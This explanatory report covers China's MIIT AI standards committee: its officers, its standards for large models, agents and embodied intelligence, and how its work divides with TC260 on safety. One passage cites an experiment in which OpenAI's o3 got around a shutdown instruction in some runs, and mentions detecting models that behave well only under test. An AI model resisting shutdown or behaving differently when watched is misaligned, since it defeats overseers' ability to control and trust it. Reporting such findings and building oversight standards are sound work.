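# The AI Standardization Technical Committee of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT/TC1)

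## What is the committee, and who runs it?

The AI Standardization Technical Committee, or MIIT/TC1, is a body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) that writes voluntary technical standards for artificial intelligence. The ministry announced it in December 2024. It has 41 members from research institutes, universities and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, runs its secretariat.

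A technical standard fixes terms, test methods or minimum requirements, so that developers, buyers and inspectors can all refer to the same thing. Most of MIIT/TC1's remit is industrial, covering datasets, hardware and software platforms, but it also includes model evaluation and AI risks, which make the committee relevant to readers interested in AI safety. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a paper that looks for Chinese equivalents of the British and American AI safety institutes, singles out five institutions, including CAICT for its work on evaluations.

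There is little public evidence about the committee, and much of it comes from the ministry, CAICT, or the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China project (SESEC). European standards bodies and the European Commission fund SESEC to follow Chinese standardization and lobby on technical matters. SESEC's slides for a September 2025 webinar, *China's AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025), give the fullest account in English of the committee's officers.

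### Chinese standards and the bodies that write them

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the market regulator SAMR, oversees national standards, which carry the prefix GB. Under China's Standardization Law, companies must follow mandatory standards, marked GB alone, while the state encourages them to adopt recommended ones, marked GB/T.

In practice, a recommended standard can carry more weight than its voluntary status suggests. SESEC's example of a mandatory standard is GB 45438-2025, on how to label AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Its example of a recommended one is GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services. That standard grew out of a technical document written to support the government's 2023 measures on generative AI, so a company that has to satisfy a regulator under those measures has good reason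 to treat it as more than advice.

Industry standards rank below national ones. A ministry issues them for its own sector, and they too are recommended. MIIT approves them in large batches. TMTPost (钛媒体) reported that it approved 274 at once on 17 November 2026, including 92 for electronics, 65 for telecommunications, 41 for light industry and 28 for textiles. One sets technical requirements for systems that generate data for embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines).

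The China Communications Standards Association, CCSA (2024), summarized the limits on industry standards in a newsletter item about the market regulator's own standards, though the wording is general. A ministry should not write an industry standard where a recommended national one already exists, or for ordinary products and services, technical requirements that cut across departments and industries, or the internal workings of the administration. The restriction on cross-industry requirements is awkward for AI, which cuts across nearly every industry. The rules also forbid industry standards that set licensing, certification or approval requirements, and they forbid anyone to use a standard to restrict competition. If MIIT applies the same rules, MIIT/TC1 could define a test for a large model but could not make passing it a condition of a licence.

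Association standards come from outside the state. Learned societies, trade associations, chambers of commerce and industrial alliances issue them, according to a call from Guangdong's industry department for examples of their successful use (广东省工业和信息化厅, 2024). The department particularly wanted association standards that fill gaps in the national and industry standards or set stricter figures.

Two other standards committees are relevant to this report. TC260 is the national cybersecurity standards committee. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, keeps much of its influence over AI governance through TC260, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. SC42 is the AI subcommittee of TC28, the national information technology standards committee. SESEC (2026) describes SC42 as the Chinese mirror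 of the international AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under MIIT, hosts the secretariats of both TC260 and SC42, as SESEC notes in *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* (2026). CESI and CAICT are therefore under the same ministry, and MIIT was already involved in these two national committees when it set up MIIT/TC1.

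The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so English versions of the same title differ. A cybersecurity committee such as TC260 can therefore take up the safety of AI systems using the same word. TC260 did so explicitly in March 2026, when it announced a group whose name Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) translates as "AI Safety Standards Working Group".

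### From the preparatory plan to the first meeting

The ministry's undated preparatory plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, proposed an "authoritative expert" as chairman, vice-chairs from research institutes, and members from AI companies, institutes, universities, associations and third-party bodies. It named CAICT as host of the secretariat, responsible for providing working conditions and funding.

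They also told the committee to start with the most urgently needed standards, focusing on large models. It was then to train companies to apply the standards in research, production and management, with help from industry alliances and local governments. It was also to help write international standards and bring them into use in China.

The formal notice is dated 22 November 2024, but the ministry didn't publish it until 13 December, as Coco Feng reported in the South China Morning Post article *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members on new China AI standards committee*. SESEC's slides give 22 November as the date of the announcement. The ministry and three other agencies had already published national guidelines for AI standardization, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which set a target of more than 50 new national and industry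 standards by 2026.

The notice lists fewer subjects than the plan. The right-hand column below follows the English wording in ChainCatcher's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has established a Standardization Technical Committee* (2024), a news item that relays a report from a Chinese financial newswire.

| Area of work in the plan | Standards foreseen in the plan | Subjects in the notice |
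|---|---|---|
| General foundations | Terminology, evaluation and testing, reference architecture, operation and maintenance | Evaluation and testing, operation and maintenance |
| Supporting infrastructure | Datasets, basic hardware, software platforms | Datasets, basic hardware, software platforms |
| Algorithms and models | Foundation models, industry-specific models | Large models |
| Operations management | Guides to applying large models, application maturity, application development management | Application maturity, application development management |
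| Safety governance | Risk identification and prevention, safety governance, science and technology ethics, data security, information security | AI risks |

The safety row shrank the most, from five subjects to one, and no longer names ethics, data security or information security. MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024), a separate summary of the notice, likewise ends its list with "AI risk". SESEC's slides have "AI risk & governance", which may be a looser rendering. Data security and information security may have been dropped because TC260 already covered them, but neither summary of the notice gives a reason.

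ChainCatcher's version introduces the list with "such as", so the list is open-ended and doesn't bar the committee from working on the missing subjects. In September 2025, SESEC still listed trustworthy governance and AI ethics among the committee's initial areas of work, in wording that closely follows the plan. In April 2026, the committee's secretary-general, Wei Kai, reported on its progress to an industry meeting in Wuhan. SESEC's account, *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026), includes safety governance among the key areas of work.

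The committee met for the first time in Beijing on 27 December 2024. Its members approved a charter, detailed rules for the secretariat, procedures for drafting and revising standards, and a list of priorities for 2025, according to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*.

Three days later the ministry described the committee as the first of its kind that it had established. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the announcement in *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024) and linked it to a call by the Communist Party's annual economic conference for an "AI-plus" initiative to spread AI through the economy. The reasons Xinhua gave were the growth of the AI industry and "new industrialization", and it did not mention risk.

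### The 41 members

One chairman, one executive vice-chairman, four vice-chairs, a secretary-general and 34 ordinary members make up the 41, by SESEC's count. The chairman is Zheng Zhiming, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom SESEC names in its report on the committee's December 2025 plenary, *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. The slides give the other officers:

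| Office | Name | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Executive vice-chairman | Yu Xiaohui | President of CAICT |
| Vice-chair | Liu Xiangang | CESI |
| Vice-chair | Wang Yunhui | Fifth Institute of MIIT |
| Vice-chair | Huang Tiejun | Peking University |
| Vice-chair | Zhou Bowen | Pujiang Lab (the Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
| Secretary-general | Wei Kai | Director of CAICT's AI institute |

Industry has seats on the committee, but none of the seven officers, who are in a position to set the agenda, comes from a company. Four of them work for institutes under the ministry, including two at CAICT.

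Hosting the committee's secretariat further strengthens CAICT's position. The preparatory plan, the notice and SESEC's slides all place the secretariat at CAICT, and Wang Yuntao directs the secretariat's office. CAICT also hosts the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that had 1,102 members when SESEC (2025) described it, so the institute that runs the committee also organises a large part of the industry for which the committee writes standards.

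Some of the officers hold posts in related bodies. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists Liu Xiangang as secretary-general of TC28, SC42's parent committee, and Xiong Jijun, an MIIT official, as its chairman. Wen Ku, who chairs the CCSA, advises MIIT/TC1. Because of these ties, the people concerned know one another's plans, though the committees may still be rivals.

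The companies sent a mixture of engineers' managers and standards specialists. Feng names four of their people:

- Ma Yanjun, who runs Baidu's AI technology ecosystem
- Judy Zhu Hongru, vice-president for standardization at Alibaba's cloud unit
- Jiang Jie, the Tencent vice-president in charge of its AI Lab
- You Fang, head of Huawei's standardization department

Feng also lists SenseTime, the voice-recognition company iFlyTek, Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, the chip designer Moore Threads and the carmaker Changan. TechNode's report lists the robot maker Unitree. The three state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, have people on the committee, as do Peking University and Tsinghua University.

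According to MLex, the ministry attached the full list of members to its notice. The English accounts name only some of the members, so they give only a minimum for each type of employer. Together they identify 13 companies, including the carriers, so businesses hold at least 13 of the 41 seats and probably more.

### Member organisations and working groups

Besides the committee's 41 individual members, organisations can join as member units (成员单位) and take part in its working groups. SESEC reports that Wei Kai put the number of member units at over 800 at the plenary of 31 December 2025, and he put it at over 1,000 in April 2026. SC42, which dates from 2020, had 602 member organisations in September 2025, so MIIT/TC1 overtook it in nominal membership within about a year.

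A thousand organisations with this kind of membership can supply drafts, comments and test cases, but they do not sit among the 41. In September 2026 the Shenzhen Internet of Things Industry Association celebrated its admission in a notice that 榴莲 (2026) posted on a trade site for the radio-tagging industry. The association spoke of official recognition and a voice in building the national AI standards system, though it described what it had obtained more precisely as a qualification for entry and a seat in a working group. Until then it had produced 30 standards, all of them association standards, two of which had become local standards in Shenzhen.

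The committee has eight working groups, all of which reported on their year's work and their plans for 2026 at the December plenary. SESEC does not name the groups or their leaders, and its April report again gives only the number of groups. The closest thing to a description of how the work is divided is Wei Kai's statement that the committee had drawn up standards guidelines for 11 key areas, including large model evaluation, the joint design of hardware and software, and AI engineering. Inferring the groups' names from these areas would be guesswork, because the areas do not map neatly onto the eight groups.

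The ministry monitors the committee's work closely. Xie Shaofeng, the ministry's chief engineer, addressed more than 500 participants at the plenary and asked for standards work that was "fast, superior, and strong". He wanted the committee to quickly become a leading standards organisation with significant international influence.

### The ministry's later committees

MIIT/TC1 was the first in a series of committees. In 2025 the ministry created MIIT/TC2, for pilot testing in manufacturing, with 80 members and a secretariat at the ministry's Fifth Institute (GMT8 Press, 2025). By the end of that year the numbering had reached MIIT/TC8.

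The eighth committee, MIIT/TC8, is the closest to MIIT/TC1 in subject. The ministry established it on 26 December 2025 to write industry standards for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, and gave the secretariat to the Chinese Institute of Electronics. It has 76 members, more than half of them from companies, all of which are Chinese-owned, according to SESEC.

Xie Shaofeng chairs it himself, whereas an academician chairs MIIT/TC1. Two of its vice-chairs come from robot makers: Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AGIBOT. CESI, CAICT and the Fifth Institute each supply a deputy secretary-general. It has six working groups on record, which cover general questions, limbs and components, brain-inspired and intelligent computing, complete machines and systems, applications, and safety. At its first public event, in February 2026, the committee identified 52 standards as urgent,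 including some on safety protocols.

MIIT/TC1's subjects overlap with those of MIIT/TC8. MIIT/TC1 had its own standard for testing embodied intelligence ready for approval in December 2025, within days of MIIT/TC8's founding, and Wei Kai still listed embodied intelligence among MIIT/TC1's key areas the following April. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists Gong Huiqi of CAICT as both a deputy secretary-general and a member of MIIT/TC8. This gives CAICT, which runs MIIT/TC1's secretariat, at least one direct channel for settling how the committees divide their work.

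The industrial software committee followed in October 2026. It covers key technologies, products and services, applications, data exchange between programs, and what the ministry calls ecosystem building. Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部工业软件标准化技术委员会成立*, reported for Xinhua that the committee held its founding meeting in Hangzhou and that the Fifth Institute was given the secretariat. At their first full session, the members approved a charter, working rules for the secretariat and procedures for writing standards, much the same documents that MIIT/TC1 had adopted in Beijing two years earlier.

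## What standards has it made for large models and their evaluation?

By April 2026, MIIT had issued 23 of the committee's industry standards, and the committee had another 261 in research or at the proposal stage. Most of the known titles cover what an industrial buyer would want to know, such as what a platform for training models must do, how well a company uses a large model, or whether a robot can carry out a task. Much of this programme comes from guidelines the ministry published about five months before it set up the committee.

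### The 2024 guidelines

Four bodies issued the guidelines: MIIT, the CAC, SAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state's economic planning agency. The document carries the date 5 June 2024 and went online on 2 July. An English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), lists the seven parts into which the agencies divided the field:

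- general foundations, such as terminology, testing and evaluation
- supporting infrastructure, meaning data, chips, computing centres and software
- key technologies, including large models, embodied intelligence and agents (systems that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence)
- products and services, such as robots and digital humans
- uses in manufacturing
- uses in other industries, such as finance and healthcare
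- safety and governance

The agencies' targets for 2026 were for China to produce more than 50 new national and industry standards, help write at least 20 international ones, and have more than 1,000 companies publicise, apply and promote AI standards. A company could count towards the last target without anyone checking that it meets a particular standard.

The guidelines call for standards on training, inference (running a trained model) and deployment of large models. These include general technical requirements, evaluation metrics and methods, and ways to grade the maturity of a model service and assess what a model generates. A separate heading for testing and evaluation covers how mature a technology is, how well the parts of an AI system fit together, how developed an industry is and how far a company has adopted AI.

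Evaluation in this sense is mostly about quality and readiness. Tests for dangerous capabilities, a concern of the British and American AI safety institutes, would belong in the seventh part of the guidelines, if anywhere. The Chinese text of that part lists safety testing, robustness, traceability and the assessment of ethical risks. The guidelines place the autonomous operation of agents under key technologies, as a technical matter.

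### How an industry standard is made

Two feeder bodies do most of the preparatory research. One is CCSA TC602, an AI committee with 14 working groups. At the Wuhan meeting in April 2026, it launched a call for papers on possible standards. Its vice-chair, Nan Xinsheng, said mature results would either support MIIT/TC1's industry standards or become CCSA association standards, according to SESEC.

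The committee's other source of early research is the AIIA, the industry alliance whose secretariat CAICT hosts. According to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, the alliance had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups in February 2026, and had published 58 technical specifications in 2025. It also develops tests, including a benchmark for AI hardware and software and the second version of a safety benchmark. Wei Kai, who presented the alliance's annual report as head of its General Group, is also MIIT/TC1's secretary-general.

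Once a proposal is ready, the ministry puts it into a draft plan and invites comments. Each entry gives the standard's title and type, the time allowed, the responsible ministry department, the body that will manage the standard and the main drafters. The final plan can also rank projects. In MIIT's *2025年第一批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), a final plan for industries other than AI, priority projects have one to five stars and basic or general ones have a circle. The ministry counted 137 of the 252 projects in these two groups. Its criteria included urgent industrial need, market demand and fit with existing standards.

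The drafters then write the text, and a working group reviews it. At its December 2025 plenary, the committee introduced an AI agent for this stage. The agent looks for missing elements in a draft and lists corrections, according to SESEC. The finished draft goes to the ministry, which approves it in a numbered announcement along with many other standards.

The last step is promotion, which is important because companies are free to ignore an industry standard. In June 2026 Fan Bin, an official in MIIT's science and technology department, told a press conference that issuing a standard was only the start of putting it into practice. The ministry planned campaigns to get companies to adopt important AI standards, and would select products that showed the standards' value. MIIT/TC1 separately planned demonstration zones where companies would apply its standards.

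### The March 2025 project plan

MIIT's draft plan of March 2025, *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）*, contains 46 AI projects. It assigns 27 to MIIT/TC1, 11 to CESI, and eight, all on AI in steelmaking, to the national committee for pig iron and ferroalloys. It also assigns MIIT/TC1 five projects on humanoid robots. Every project is for a recommended standard and has a 12-month schedule.

In its draft plan of June 2024, the ministry assigned all 12 AI projects to CESI and allowed 24 months for each. That was only one of the year's batches, so CESI may not have received all of that year's AI projects. In the batch nine months later, the ministry halved the time allowed and gave CAICT's new committee more than half of the AI projects.

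CAICT is among the drafters of all 27 of the committee's AI projects. It comes first in the list for 15 of them and second for the other 12, behind the Nanjing New Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Large technology companies such as Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud unit appear again and again, but so do banks, telecoms carriers and other companies that use AI. The drafters of a standard on automated quality inspection include Siemens's Chinese subsidiary. Five of the projects give a fair idea of the range:

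| Subject | Type of standard | Some of the drafters besides CAICT |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI | Technical requirements | Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, China Mobile |
| Coordination among several agents | Technical requirements | Baidu, SenseTime, the security company 360, Bank of Communications |
| Maturity of large-model applications | Assessment method | Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, China Minsheng Bank |
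| Open-source maturity of large models | Technical requirements | DeepSeek, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, ZTE |
| What counts as an AI company | Method of identification | A Beijing technology development centre, an AI society in Jiangsu, an AI trade association in Shenzhen |

Five of the 27 projects are about agents. Two are in the table, and the other three cover platforms for building agents, agent services, and agents for data analysis. CESI is one of the drafters of the platform standard, so the two institutes do sometimes work on the same text.

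The work of MIIT/TC1 and CESI overlaps less comfortably on open-source models. MIIT/TC1 was to define open-source maturity, and CESI had one project on measuring the influence of open-source models and another on grading how open a model is. DeepSeek, which is known for releasing the weights of its models, is listed as a drafter only of MIIT/TC1's standard, where it shares a say with ten other organisations in what "mature" open-source practice means.

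A maturity assessment usually sorts organisations or services into levels. The plan does not describe the levels for large-model applications, but a later document shows what such a method can contain. In October 2026, China Central Television reported that the market regulator, SAMR, had issued national guidance on grading the services of steel-industry models. The guidance sets out the capabilities to examine, the indicators, the rules for assigning a level and the assessment method. SAMR also issued two companion documents, one on datasets and one on classifying uses of AI. The titles of these two documents nearly match those of two CESI projects in the March 2025 plan, so work planned as an industry standard may end up at national level.

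The project on identifying AI companies is less technical, but it could affect many statistics. At the Wuhan meeting, a ministry official, Du Guangda, said China had more than 6,200 AI companies and that the core industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Both figures depend on what counts as an AI company. The committee had a companion project on the boundaries of the AI industry, and SESEC reported in April 2026 that standards on both subjects had been approved. No individual company was among the drafters of either, which seems sensible since companies might gain from a favourable definition.

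None of the committee's projects in this batch has a title about safety, and none had the main purpose of testing whether a model is safe. A title is weak evidence of a standard's contents, though, and requirements for agentic AI might well include limits on permissions or a way for people to intervene. The committee's plans for safety standards came separately and are covered in the next section.

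### The embodied intelligence benchmark

The committee's test method for embodied intelligence is the clearest example of a standard in use. Its project number, 2024-1328T-YD, shows that it belongs to the ministry's 2024 programme. The committee first met at the end of December 2024, so it probably took over the project rather than starting it.

CAICT wrote the standard with more than 40 other organisations. It sets a common framework, methods and metrics for testing robots and similar systems, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026). Testers look at basic capabilities, then at reasoning, and then at whether the system can carry a task through from start to finish. They can use four methods:

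- static simulation
- dynamic simulation
- tests in a real environment
- a combination of these

Wei Kai, speaking for CAICT, said the standard was needed because developers tune models by hand for particular hardware, so a changed component or an unfamiliar room can make the whole system fail. He expected a common test to help buyers tell real ability from a staged demonstration, steer research money towards China's industrial strengths and, once adopted abroad, help Chinese robot makers export. He described safety as a benefit of testing how stable and reliable a robot is in complex surroundings, which is a narrower concern than whether its model might pursue harmful goals.

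The standard was awaiting publication at the plenary of 31 December 2025. SESEC described it as recently released in its account of the meeting on 9 April 2026, so MIIT appears to have issued it early that year. It took effect on 1 June. Its number is YD/T 6770-2026, according to a promotional article about Huawei's cloud business, which helped write the standard. A companion standard, YD/T 6771-2026, covers the quality of datasets for embodied intelligence.

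By the December plenary, before the method was published, CAICT's AI institute had organised a first round of tests based on the finished draft. The round, called EAI Bench, covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot body, and six companies completed it. This shows that CAICT can run the test, but SESEC does not name the companies or give any scores, so it is unclear how demanding the test is.

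CAICT thus runs the committee's secretariat, led the drafting and tests companies against the result. A practical argument for this arrangement is that someone has to try out a test method before it becomes a standard, and CAICT has a laboratory to do so.

It also creates a conflict of interest. CAICT gains influence, and possibly income, if the industry adopts tests that CAICT's own laboratory is well placed to run. Companies that help write the standard can prepare for the test early, and they have a reason to stay on good terms with CAICT. SESEC does not mention fees, so it is unclear whether CAICT charges for the service. Having an independent laboratory repeat the tests and publish the scores would be a good check on the method.

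The test is voluntary, and the ministry probably can't make passing it a condition of a licence. But a buyer could ask for a pass in a contract, and the test may come to matter that way.

### Output to the end of 2026

In SESEC's English account of Wei Kai's figures for 30 December 2025, 88 standards had passed working group review, while 52 were pending ministry approval, 18 were under research and 22 were awaiting final approval. The 88 should not be read as a total of published standards. The last three figures add up to 92, not 88, and the account has no explanation of how the two kinds of approval differ. The 52 may have been proposals that the ministry had yet to accept as projects, and the 22 may have been finished texts. This is a guess, but it fits quite well with the next count, of 23 standards published by April.

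The latest overall count of the committee's standards is from April 2026. The count is clearer for standards the ministry had issued than for the 261 in the pipeline, some of which were still at the research stage and might never become formal projects.

In August, Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of MIIT, told a press conference that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, according to 中国网's *工信部：我国已有近200项人工智能关键标准成功研制* (2026). He did not attribute them to the committee or say when the count began, so the figure can't be added to the committee's 23 and is only a rough guide to whether China has met the target of 50 new standards.

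The financial outlet Yicai reported on 31 August that MIIT had approved a series of standards for large-model platforms, with CAICT as lead drafter. The series covers data processing, training, inference, and the scheduling and maintenance of computing resources. Four of the standards took effect on 1 November 2026. At least two of the subjects, training platforms and the maintenance of computing resources, match projects that the March 2025 plan gave to MIIT/TC1.

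Yicai describes the series as a reference for developing, building, assessing and choosing platforms. Yicai's report gives no thresholds or test procedures, so readers can't judge from it how a supplier would prove compliance or how many existing platforms would fall short. The report does make clear that the standards cover the software and computing around a model, so a platform could meet a scheduling requirement, for example, regardless of how the model running on it behaves.

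Three ministry announcements from November 2026 each open with the title of an AI standard. MIIT's announcement no. 29 (2026) approved 796 standards, and announcement no. 30 approved the batch of 274 that TMTPost reported. Both carry the date 10 November, although the ministry didn't post them until the 16th. Announcement no. 33, dated 27 November and posted on 7 December, approved another 213. The announcements do not say in their main text which body wrote the AI standards, but the March 2025 plan has a close match for each:

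| Announcement | AI standard at its head | Closest project in the March 2025 plan | Body responsible in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 29 | Systems for monitoring pollution from steelworks | Online monitoring and early warning of pollution from steelworks | Pig iron and ferroalloy committee |
| No. 30 | Systems that generate data for embodied intelligence | Data generation for embodied intelligence | CESI |
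| No. 33 | Model management platforms | Platforms for managing model assets | MIIT/TC1 |

If the matches are right, only the last of the three came from the committee, and projects with a 12-month schedule took about 20 months from the draft plan to approval. The schedule may have started later, with the final plan.

The committee's five humanoid robot projects seem to have moved to MIIT/TC8, the ministry's newer robotics committee. 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026) reported that Announcement no. 30 included five humanoid standards under MIIT/TC8. They cover intelligence assessment, key components and training, the same three subjects as the five projects that MIIT/TC1 received in March 2025.

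## How does it share the work with TC260 and SC42, above all on AI safety?

MIIT/TC1 has a programme of safety standards, but TC260 has gone further and has more authority. TC260 has begun drafting two AI standards that companies will have to follow. MIIT/TC1 overlaps with SC42 mostly on general subjects, such as evaluating models and judging how well companies use AI. Their rivalry is partly between two of MIIT's own institutes, CAICT and CESI.

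### The committee's safety guide

One of the committee's working groups deals with safety and governance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. On 27 March 2025 the committee released a draft guide to the safety standards it planned to write over the next two to three years. The draft covers seven areas:

- governance capability
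- infrastructure security
- network security
- data security
- algorithm and model security
- application security
- the use of AI for security

Several of these are common cybersecurity topics. Concordia AI identified four planned subjects relevant to the risks of the most advanced models: interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), risk classification, the safety of agent applications, and risk governance.

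The committee issued the final guide in July 2025, as MIIT's institute CAICT noted in a January 2026 report on AI safety governance. The guide is titled *工业和信息化领域人工智能安全治理标准体系建设指南（2025版）*, roughly "Guide to Building a Standards System for AI Safety Governance in Industry and Information Technology (2025 Edition)". CAICT mentions it only in passing, so it is unclear whether the final version kept all the draft's subjects or its timetable.

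A guide of this kind is a plan, and each standard in it still has to go through the ministry's usual procedure. At least three industry standard projects have "safety governance" in their titles:

- **Risk management.** CAICT leads a project on what an organisation needs in order to manage the risks of AI systems, including staffing, procedures and controls.
- **Threat intelligence.** In November 2025 MIIT asked for comments on a standard for sharing information about security threats, according to GMT8 Press's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publicly solicits opinions* (2025).
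- **Model Context Protocol.** In March 2026 the ministry asked for comments on security requirements for applications that use this protocol, which connects language models to outside data and tools. The evidence is a headline listed beside 每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026).

MIIT/TC1 is the most likely body to manage all three, but this is an inference. CESI also manages AI industry standards for the ministry, and their titles follow the same pattern. It is also unclear whether the ministry has issued any standard under the guide.

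CAICT has also worked on AI safety outside the standards system. On 24 December 2024, three days before the committee first met, 17 companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei endorsed the AI Safety Commitments, which CAICT drafted through the AIIA. The companies promised to fund safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open, and support research on advanced risks, especially those of agents and robots.

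The commitments had 22 signatories by January 2026. CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their safety practices in July 2025. Nobody can enforce the commitments, and Concordia AI notes that they put less weight on defining critical risk thresholds than the commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. CAICT suggests using sandbox tests and outside partners to verify the disclosures, which implies that no one routinely checks them now.

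### TC260's framework and working group

TC260's safety work starts from a general document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which it has updated every September. Version 1.0, from 2024, classifies risks, proposes technical and organisational measures against them, and gives separate guidance to developers, service providers and users.

Version 2.0 followed in 2025 and introduced five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's comparison of the two versions, the level depends on where and how widely the system is used and how intelligent it is. TC260 then began work on a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications, which could turn this part of the framework into more formal rules.

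TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. It prepared the text under the CAC's guidance, with help from the CAC's data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

One of the five principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is to prevent loss of control. In the preface, TC260 points to signs that models are beginning to improve themselves, and asks whether people could become unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of progress. The longest of the three appendices is a risk management framework for agents.

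The framework is guidance, and TC260 relies on standards to put it into practice. It sought comments on a draft list of these standards from 26 January to 21 February 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025). The draft covers 24 existing and future standards. Concordia AI found that it included planned standards on loss of control, safety alignment, risk assessment, agents and testing benchmarks, as well as existing work on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One proposed guide would cover how developers can build guardrails against loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

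In spring 2026 TC260 created Working Group 9 to take charge of AI standards. The group's chairman, Zhou Bowen, is also a vice-chair of MIIT/TC1. The group had 89 member organisations when it held its first meeting in Zhuhai, during a TC260 standards week from 31 March to 3 April. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that members discussed eight new proposals, five standards already in development and two mandatory standards.

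One of these would set basic security requirements for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The CAC published draft rules for these services in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026, and TC260 was writing the standard in parallel so that the two would match. The proposed standard has a basic and an enhanced level. Participants raised issues such as over-reliance on AI, the protection of children, and how users could delete what a service remembers about them. The group's leaders expected approval in April 2027.

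The other mandatory standard covers agents. The CAC proposed it, and China Mobile leads the drafting.

### How the two committees compare

| | MIIT/TC1 | TC260 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rank | Industry standards, all recommended | National standards, recommended or mandatory |
| Main government sponsor | MIIT | CAC, with SAC overseeing it as a national committee |
| Link to regulation | Supports industrial policy, with no known safety standard tied to a specific regulation | Writes some standards to support CAC rules |
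| Safety subjects | Security of infrastructure, data, models and applications, plus interpretability and risk governance | Many of the same subjects, plus loss of control, alignment and misuse for cyberattacks |
| Foreign companies | None among the 13 companies identified on the 41-member committee | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm in Working Group 9 |

The last row compares different kinds of bodies. Working Group 9 and MIIT/TC1's working groups both admit organisations, and Siemens's Chinese subsidiary has helped draft at least one MIIT/TC1 standard. Some of the committee's thousand or so member units may well be foreign. Still, a foreign company that wants to influence China's AI safety rules has a clearer route through TC260, and more reason to use it, since those rules may bind its products.

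The link to regulation probably matters more than the difference in subjects. The CAC can propose a mandatory standard and have it written alongside its own rules, an arrangement MIIT/TC1 doesn't have.

Higher rank does not guarantee compliance, though. TC260's recommended standard for generative AI services has detailed provisions on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. CSET, in the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, doubted whether the stricter measures could be enforced while Chinese developers were competing so fiercely and releasing models so quickly.

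CAICT's January 2026 report covers the more extreme risks. It cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model got around a shutdown instruction in 7 of 100 runs, and it discusses ways to detect models that behave well only when tested. But judging by their titles, none of the three safety governance projects deals with such behaviour. They look more like extensions of ordinary corporate security, which fits a ministry whose main concern is getting industry to use AI.

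There is enough safety work for both committees. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media in September 2026 that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and regulators' spot checks. CAICT's laboratories could do some of the third-party testing, whichever committee writes the standard.

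### What a developer of agents would have to follow

Agents show the difference in practice. Suppose a company sells an assistant that runs on a phone and can operate other apps for its user. TC260's mandatory standard would apply to it, because the proposal covers agents on personal devices or in the cloud that can call system or local tools. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties under it. According to SESEC, the draft has requirements on:

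- identifying the agent
- its use of system permissions and tools
- the data it collects and uses
- human intervention in high-risk operations
- the protection of inputs and outputs
- logs and continuous monitoring
- blocking abnormal behaviour and shutting the agent down in an emergency

Another TC260 group has proposed a standard on the data that agents process. Developers would have to check that a running agent is authorised to retrieve information, call a tool or write to long-term memory. Summaries and other derived data would be subject to the same requirements as the original data. For some high-impact uses, such as in critical infrastructure, two people might have to verify an action.

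The same company could ignore MIIT/TC1's five agent standards without breaking the law. But the banks and telecoms carriers that helped draft the standards might ask suppliers to meet them in a tender.

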